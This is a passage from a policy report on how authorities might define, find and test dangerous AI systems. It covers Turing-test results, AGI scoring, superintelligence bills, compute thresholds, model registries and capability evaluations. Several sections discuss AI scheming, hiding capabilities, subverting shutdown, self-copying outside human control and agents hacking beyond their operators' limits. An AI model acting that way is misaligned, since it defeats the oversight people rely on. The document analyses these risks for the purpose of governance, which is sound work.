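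| Dangerous capabilities | Closely, for the dangers on the list | Early, if the threshold is well below the level that does harm | Often on the scores, less often on whether they amount to crossing the threshold |
| Harmful tendencies | Closely for an AI acting on its own, hardly at all for people using an obedient one | Uncertain. The behaviour may first appear in a real incident | Poorly, because the rate depends on the situation the tester sets up |
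| Consciousness | No known connection | None | No |

### Human likeness

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people play Turing's three-player game with modern language models. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers from Prolific. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system at the same time on a split screen. After five minutes, the interrogator decided which was the human and gave a reason. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

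The AI player was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. In others they also had instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human.

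| System | Instructions | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who could not tell the players apart would pick the AI as the human half the time. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, and so more often than the real human. This result held in both the student experiment and its replication with online workers.

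In a simpler version of the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a single player and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed as human in 49.7 per cent of these games. Their *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) put the figure at 54 per cent. Humans passed in about two thirds of games in both studies.

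These results are weak evidence of how powerful a system is. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without adding any knowledge or skill. With basic instructions, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a 1960s program with a handful of rules, and GPT-4o scored slightly below ELIZA. A regulator who ranked systems by human likeness would therefore have placed ELIZA above GPT-4o.

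The interrogators also rarely tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and they most often cited writing style as the reason for their verdicts. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a player did not know something any AI should know. To win, a model therefore has to hide part of what it knows, like the machine in Turing's paper that gets its sums wrong on purpose. An examiner looking for danger instead needs a test in which the system shows everything it can do.

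Jones and Bergen describe the game as a strong test of a narrower ability, standing in for a person without anyone noticing. That ability can be dangerous. Wintermute recruited its accomplices through an invented personality, and a real system could deceive an employee into handing over a password. But passing for human in a short chat is much easier than persuading somebody to commit a crime, and a system that attacks computers directly does not need to talk to anyone.

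### Scoring general intelligence

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI that can match humans across most mental work, and *superintelligence* means one that surpasses them. Both terms are vague. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without consulting psychometrics, the science of mental testing, which already defines the term.

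Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did consult it. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025) they take a well-educated adult as the standard. An AGI must have at least that person's range of mental skills and be at least as good at them. To measure this they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human cognition into broad abilities and rests on a long history of testing people. They adapt it into ten domains:

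- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It scored 7 points for reasoning, up from zero for GPT-4. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

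This makes it far easier to decide whether a system is AGI than arguing about the meaning of "intelligence" would. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance, so that a developer cannot declare success by picking the tests its model passes. The framework also finds that the definition does not specify whether performing well when prompted is enough, a gap that matters for decisions.

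The total also hides which abilities a system is strong or weak in. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every domain the same weight. A system that scored 90 per cent on speed and zero on storing memories would still get 9 points for the two, although he doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. Equal weighting is also wrong for safety testing, because hearing and reasoning are worth ten points each even though a system does not need to hear to break into a bank.

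The definition covers cognitive abilities, and its largest omission is agency, the ability to pursue a goal independently over a long period. An AI that can work unsupervised for days might take control of something even if it scores lower than an AI that answers every question brilliantly but does nothing between questions. The higher-scoring AI could take control only if people acted on its answers. A rising total score is still a good reason to test a model more closely, since general ability helps with most dangerous tasks.

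### AGI as a term in a contract

For several years, a large commercial agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. The two companies therefore had opposing interests in whether AGI was judged to exist. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The software developer Simon Willison traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

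The charter's wording was too loose for that purpose. According to a December 2024 report by the news site The Information, which Willison quotes, the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum due to its earliest investors. Two accountants could probably agree on whether a system had met this test, but the test has no relation to danger. A dangerous system could earn nothing and so never meet it.

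In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process had not changed. But on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that mention neither AGI nor a panel. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the news site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause is dead.

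OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The panel was supposed to check claims like this, but under the new terms no payment or licence depended on the answer.

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace the test with dates because they were dividing money, but a safety authority can't, because nobody knows when a system will become dangerous. It can still learn from the episode that a verdict on AGI is harder to trust when much depends on it, and that appointing experts does not help much if they have to apply a vague definition.

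### Superintelligence in two bills

Legislators have tried to define superintelligence in bills with very different consequences. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Under their definition, an artificial superintelligence has, or could easily acquire through modification, all of these characteristics:

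1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

This is closer to the danger than an intelligence score, because it includes autonomy and escape from control. But "potentially" and "could plausibly" leave a lot to the examiner's judgment. It would be almost impossible to prove that a capable model could not plausibly get around its controls.

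The vague definition does limited harm in this bill because developers' duties do not depend on it. The bill would require developers to submit every model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, whether or not anyone considered it superintelligent. Officials would use the results to advise Congress on how close systems were to superintelligence and on possible responses, including nationalisation. Counting operations is a crude way to find dangerous models, but two people with the same records will get roughly the same number.

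In the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, by contrast, the definition determines what is a crime. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September and Casar in the House a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not yet released.

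After the pause, companies would need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems. The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, both versions were still in committee.

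The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The version they introduced sets the threshold at exceeding human performance across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If Brockman was right about Astra, the earlier wording would probably have banned a product that OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. A model that only equals human performance would not meet the later threshold.

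Both versions have an alternative test of whether a system could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. This definition matches the danger more closely than the others discussed here, and it applies whether the AI acts on its own initiative or on its owner's orders. But examiners can't test for this ability directly, because they can't let a model attempt a coup. They would have to infer the answer from smaller abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and two examiners could weigh the same evidence differently.

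Readers already disagree about what the bill covers. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes the bill's definition of superintelligence as including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. Tom's Guide treats such dangerous capabilities as a separate category that the bill would restrict. If any one of these abilities made a system superintelligent, models already in use would be illegal, since OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their models speed up AI research. People who could face prison under the bill need to know which reading a court will adopt.

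President Trump has confused the vocabulary further. Common Dreams reports that he told his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, which would give all AI the name of its most dangerous kind.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a way its model might cause a disaster and works back to the ability that would make it possible. A complete definition of the threshold specifies who would use the model, what harm they could do, and how much the model adds to what they could do without it. The last part matters because a model that only repeats information from a library book has not made anyone more dangerous.

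The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High for cyberattack if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can use tools to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

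OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattack, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September, seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, it named Astra as its first model at that level. The burden of proof affects when a rule takes effect. A rule that applies when a developer "cannot rule out" a capability would have covered Astra 25 days earlier than one that waits for a finding.

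Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can help expert teams use novel weapons to cause far more damage than past disasters such as COVID-19.

Two testers could easily disagree about whether a model has crossed CB-2, because the threshold depends on words such as "significantly". In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true if the help falls short of novel weapons on that scale, but an outside examiner with the same results might reach a different judgment.

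Automated AI research is a less direct danger, because it could produce every other dangerous ability faster than examiners can prepare for it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a full model generation's progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. A company that relied on the speed measure would learn that it had crossed the threshold only after months of very fast progress. The ability measure can give earlier warning, but two testers would find it much harder to agree on what counts as "superhuman" than on a date.

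Some legislators are also shifting their focus from intelligence to a particular ability. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

Lists of capabilities cover only what their writers thought of and chose to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, though persuasion is one way for an AI or its owner to gain power without breaking into anything. The thresholds for cyberattack, weapons and AI research also don't measure whether a model could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. Companies write these definitions themselves and can change them, so a government that adopted them would need the power to add its own.

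### Harmful tendencies and consciousness

A test of tendencies measures what a system does when it has a choice. Sanders and Casar's summary lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the capabilities that officials should remove, but a model may be able to resist a shutdown and never do so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could hack, and they did so outside the limits their operators had set.

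Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have officials look for "scheming behavior", which means deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding true capabilities or trying to subvert oversight. Such behavior is probably the most relevant evidence when testing whether an AI might seize power on its own. The bill's list of loss-of-control scenarios is much looser and includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. By that standard, a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would count, even if its operators could switch it off at any moment.

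A measured tendency is also less stable than a measured ability. A model that has broken into a well-defended system once has shown that it can, but a model that has behaved well in a thousand trials may still behave badly in the next if the situation is new or if it can tell a test from real use. Two honest testers can report different rates of bad behavior if they invent different situations. Tests of tendency would also miss an obedient model whose owner wants to seize power.

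Consciousness is a poor thing for a safety examiner to test, though films often treat a machine according to whether it is conscious. Turing considered the objection that only a machine with real feelings could be said to think, and replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to *be* the machine, and that the same problem applies to other people. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, such as whether a system broadcasts information among its parts, and concluded that no AI of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness. But the theories conflict, so two examiners who favour different ones can inspect the same machine and disagree.

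Even a reliable test for consciousness would not identify the dangerous machines, because a system can search for flaws in a computer network without feeling anything, and one that feels may be harmless. Consciousness does affect what people owe a machine, including whether they may delete it. It could also affect safety indirectly, since people who believed an AI was suffering might help it escape.

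### A hacker that fails the intelligence tests

The choice of target matters most when different tests give different results. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model only to attack computers. With tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help, which meets OpenAI's description of Critical. It cannot see or hear, keeps no long-term memories and writes like a technical manual.

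The hacking system might get full marks for mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, plus 5 points for general knowledge. That would total 35 per cent, well below GPT-5's score. Most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment would probably recognise it as a machine within a few messages. It is not a superintelligence under Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, because it does not match humans across most domains, and it used too little computation to fall within their testing programme. It also falls below the threshold for Sanders and Casar's pause. Their ban would apply only if a court found that hacking on this scale was enough to disempower humanity, or if the separate restrictions on dangerous capabilities covered it.

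So the capability threshold is the only one of these tests that clearly covers the model, and it should. One person could use the model to do the work of a large team of hackers, any of whom might have refused or informed the police. A model that can break into well-defended systems may also be able to break out of its test environment or interfere with the equipment meant to shut it down.

Crossing the threshold justifies a close look at who can use the model and for what, but it does not prove that the model could bring about a permanent seizure of power. Victims recover from most cyberattacks, and defenders could use the same model to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

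A low result would deserve less confidence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, Common Dreams reports. They fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious argument against treating a pass as proof of safety, but it does not count against acting when a model fails, because the model has then shown a dangerous ability, even if the examiners missed others.

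Testing one model alone also doesn't establish what it can do in combination with others. The hacking model cannot run a long campaign by itself because it retains no information between sessions, but a customer could connect it to a second model that keeps records and makes plans. An examiner who tested the two separately might reasonably rate the planning model as harmless, because it has no hacking skill, and the hacking model as a limited tool. The examiner would then miss what they can do together.

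## Finding the systems that have to be tested

The hacking model in the last example would fail a capability test at once, but its developer might never tell anyone it exists. An authority can learn of a system from its developer, a company that rents out computing power, an employee who reports it, or outside experts who suspect it is more dangerous than officials assume. Only developers can routinely report every model, so most proposals begin with registration.

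### Registration as legal infrastructure

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them in a country. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has since developed the argument in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), pointing out that states have always needed registers before they could apply rules. Officials could not tax land reliably until they had maps showing each plot and its owner. The Qin dynasty imposed legal surnames in the fourth century BC, and modern governments register companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices. Hadfield calls the result of such registration *legibility*, a term from the political scientist James Scott.

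In her account, frontier models are unusually hard for regulators to understand. They have no single use, so rules for particular products don't cover them, and nobody can predict from a model's design what it will be able to do. The companies also keep their methods secret. A regulator with doubts about a car can buy one and crash-test it, but outsiders cannot afford to rebuild a frontier model and experiment on it.

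Developers would not have to test a model or meet a minimum standard to register it. They would disclose its size, training compute and data sources, any tests they had run and the risks they knew of, and the government would keep the information confidential. Hadfield and her colleagues suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because officials knew little about larger models, and did not claim that danger began there. Reading the filings would also give officials some of the expertise that governments lack.

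Under this scheme, buyers would do much of the enforcement. A business would have to check that a model's registration was valid, perhaps automatically each time its software called the model, much as employers already have to check that a new employee may work in the country. An unregistered developer would lose its customers, even if it was based abroad. Officials could also suspend a registration to halt a model's deployment quickly.

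This power of suspension makes the scheme more than strict registration, which needs no approval. If businesses must refuse unregistered models and officials can suspend an entry, registration works like a licence that is granted automatically but can be taken away. A government that only wanted information could leave the power out and would probably meet less resistance. With or without that power, checks by buyers do nothing about a developer that keeps its best model for itself.

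Hadfield found no registration regime for AI models in the United States, although China registers algorithms and chatbots. New York has since passed a law, in effect from 1 January 2027, that requires developers to register. *AI Model Registries*, a more detailed proposal that Hadfield wrote with McKernon, Glasser and others, would have developers report a model before its public deployment. A company could therefore use a new model in its own research for months before having to report it.

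Hadfield also wants a public register of AI agents, like the one for companies, so that anyone harmed by an agent could find a person or business to sue. Each entry, like one in the Turing Registry, would name a responsible owner but would not show who was giving the agent orders.

### Estimating training compute

A registration law has to specify which models it covers before anyone has tested them. Most laws use training compute, because developers plan it in advance and can check it against their records. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for a common kind of language model:

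training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the estimate for these models should count only the parameters used.

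The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This classifies it as a model with *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters:

- With 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.
- With 20 trillion tokens, it is 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over it.

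The two models might differ very little in ability. The smaller one could also reach the threshold before release with another 10²⁴ operations, about 11 per cent more, because the EU counts later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. The European Commission also accepts estimates with a margin of error of 30 per cent, so a developer that honestly reported 9 × 10²⁴ might have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

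Unlike a test of ability, a compute threshold can be applied before the model exists. The Commission expects developers to estimate the compute they will use before the main training run starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks.

### State thresholds and the size of the developer

California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach that level. Both states also reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas the EU's classification does not depend on revenue. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups Illinois with California and New York because all three have legislated on transparency, safety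 frameworks and incident reporting.

A revenue threshold exempts universities and small companies, but it can also exempt a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing. Such a laboratory also has no customers to check its registration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers, regardless of which models they build or how people use them. A company would then find it harder to avoid its duties by splitting its work among several models that each fall below the threshold. The law would still need a measure of size, and a measure based on spending on AI research or computing would cover a laboratory without customers better than one based on revenue.

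### How compute thresholds age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations needs a ninth of that after two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. A fixed computation threshold then no longer covers all the models as capable as those it was meant to include.

Estimates of how fast AI efficiency is improving vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

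| Estimate | Improvement per year | Operations needed after two years to match a 10²⁵ model |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10²³ |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of performance fell 700-fold, which is about 2.5-fold a year, though faster chips may explain part of the fall. These figures describe general performance, and the resources needed to train a model with a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

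The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading closed models. But training it took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold, based on its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

The AI Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁴ would cover a model with only 20 billion parameters trained on just over 9 trillion tokens. Many smaller companies would then have to file reports about models that are probably harmless.

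The EU's definition can also exempt models that are still dangerous. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a level the European Commission expects to rise. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold may try to show that the model falls short of that level. A model that can break into a hospital's network could therefore be exempted after competitors release better ones, even though it is as dangerous as before.

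### Designation and expert alerts in the EU

The Commission can, on its own initiative, designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Under *Recital 111* of the Act, it should consider factors such as the model's data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. A developer with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets. The list would help outsiders notice when a model is missing.

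This power should reach systems like the imaginary hacking model, with its 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but the law covers only general-purpose models. The guidelines exclude models that do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech, however much computation they used. The developer could argue that hacking is equally narrow. The model's full marks in mathematics, reasoning and writing would be good evidence against that, but a more specialised hacking model might fall outside the law.

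A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed on 1 June 2026, also helps the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send a *qualified alert* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. To do so, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

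The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Panel members prepare an alert, which they can do without waiting for a request.
2. A majority of all members, or 31 if the panel is full, must approve it.
3. The alert names a contact at the developer and gives the facts and the panel's reasons.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand information, evaluate the model or request measures from the developer, and otherwise it closes the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks do not start until it has the answer.

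An alert can also lead to designation. If the panel's experts need documents first, a third of them must support a request to the AI Office, which can refuse.

The panel can make officials consider a model that its developer has described as harmless, but it cannot make them act. Its members also know little about unreleased models, because nobody who works for a developer may join. The rules reserve four fifths of the seats for nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and call for at least one expert from each of these countries that has a suitable applicant. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, written before the appointments, Zenner (2025) feared that these quotas would keep out better-qualified people. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wanted more people with experience testing companies' advanced models from the outside.

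The AI Office can request information from developers without first receiving an alert, but only from companies it already knows about. It sent its first binding requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models, and others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

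### Cloud providers and whistleblowers

Companies that rent out computing power can reveal developers that have not reported their work to the authorities. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government track data centres able to produce frontier models and require checks on customers who use large amounts of computing power, similar to the checks banks make on their customers.

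A cloud provider can estimate training compute without seeing the model. The European Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The number of chips and the time would be on the customer's bill. A customer with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at half that rate, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

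But the provider might not know whether the chips were training a model or answering users' questions. A developer could also split the work between providers or build its own data centre, as the largest companies do. To close these gaps, providers would have to share records and data-centre owners would have to report their own use, so customers with legitimate work would lose some privacy. The records would also help find an AI that had copied itself to rented computers, since no developer would register the copies.

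Employees can report things that don't appear on any bill, such as a secret model or an executive's unusual instructions. The EU launched a confidential whistleblower tool for technology workers in summer 2026, when it also added 38 people to the AI Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. But a tip depends on an employee seeing the problem, recognising it and being willing to risk their job. A leader planning to seize power would try to keep such people out of the project, so an authority cannot rely on tips alone.

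### Models used only inside the developer

Many rules take effect when a developer releases a model, but a model can do harm earlier, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. Covering internal use and requiring notice before training let the EU learn about models earlier than a register based on release would. It is much less clear that the duties would apply to an American company that kept a model in California for its own research and never offered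 it in Europe.

The country where the developer works could close this gap by requiring the developer to give notice when it begins a large training run, then report regularly on who uses the model internally and for what. Companies would have to file paperwork for models they later abandon, and the government would hold trade secrets that foreign spies would want. Officials would also learn of the most powerful systems before the public did, and some might abuse that knowledge. Even so, this is probably the most important gap to close, because an accelerating research programme or a planned seizure of power could begin before any model is released.

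### Distilled and combined models

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The new model can acquire much of the original model's ability with far less computation. In the EU, a developer has to count the computation used to generate private training data but can leave out the computation used to train the original model.

Suppose a parent model with 300 billion active parameters took 10²⁶ operations to train. Its developer uses it to generate 1 trillion tokens of private training data. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so this step takes 6 × 10²³ operations. The developer then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total of 1.8 × 10²⁴ is less than a fifth of the EU's threshold.

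A rule based on a model's ancestry would close much of this gap. Developers would name the models each new model was derived from and report any descendant of a systemic-risk model, however little computation it took to make. The version of New York's law that legislators passed in 2025 came close. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Without such a minimum cost, the authority could receive thousands of reports about small, harmless models. A developer that had secretly trained a model on a competitor's outputs would also have good reason not to name the competitor's model.

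When a developer merges the parameters of two models, the EU counts the training compute of both, so two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each produce one above the threshold. But if a customer uses ordinary software to let the same two models exchange messages, each stays below the threshold. The Turing Registry has the same gap. An authority could close it by requiring operators to report powerful combinations of models and the tools they can use. But businesses connect models all the time, so a broad rule would produce too many reports for the authority to easily find the few that matter.

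### Extra computing at the time of use

A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. This takes more computation, but the EU counts only computation used to improve a model before deployment. If an operator ran 10,000 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters and each produced a billion tokens, the copies would use 2 × 10²⁴ operations in total, none of which would count toward the training total.

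A threshold on the computing used to run a system would cover such an operation. It would also cover every popular chatbot, because millions of small requests add up to as much computing as one large attack. A narrower rule could apply to a single customer who uses a very large amount of computing on one task with little human supervision. Cloud providers would then have to look more closely at what customers were doing, and scientists might have to explain ordinary projects.

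Developers could instead report how a model's results improve with more computing power at the time of use, and update the report when they give the model new tools. This would intrude less on customers, but the extra tests could be expensive, and a customer might still use more computing power than the developer had tested.

### Open weights

A developer releases a model with *open weights* when it publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Hadfield's power to suspend a registration works well for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because customers' software can stop calling it. Suspension might also persuade law-abiding businesses to stop using a downloaded model, but it cannot remove the copies that people already have, including those in other countries.

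Hadfield treated open models as a problem for later because they were considerably smaller than GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3's results suggest that this offers little reassurance. The AI Act exempts many open models from some documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk, whose developers must still notify the Commission.

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats someone who modifies a downloaded model as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model to ignore its safety training usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would ordinarily have nothing to report.

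An authority could lower the limit for modifiers, but many of them are hobbyists it could never find. It could ask download sites to remove a dangerous model, which would slow its spread but leave private copies in place. It would be more effective to act before publication, when examiners could test the model on the assumption that users will remove its safeguards. Testing would delay access for people who rely on open models, including university researchers who cannot afford to train their own and small companies that do not want to depend on a large one. The delay is easier to justify for open weights than for a model on the developer's own computers, because a developer that finds a danger later can withdraw the hosted model but not the downloaded copies.

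## Running the tests and reading the results

Once an authority knows a model exists, examiners can find out what it can do. They define the threat, choose tasks that represent it, get access to the model, draw out its best performance, score the results and report how uncertain they are. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, did this in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

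### From a threat to a set of tasks

A test result is hard to interpret unless the examiners have specified which dangers they are testing for. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it named two: the model might automate AI research, or it might copy itself and keep running outside human control. METR had already judged that models slightly better than GPT-5 were unlikely to do either, so it only had to establish whether the new model was a small improvement. The model's 50 per cent time horizon was 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. This was in line with the trend, and METR concluded that the risk was low.

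UK AISI tests whether somebody could use a model to take over an organisation's computer network. One of its two kinds of test is a set of narrow tasks, at four levels of difficulty, that each check a single skill. The model has to find a weakness in a target system, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

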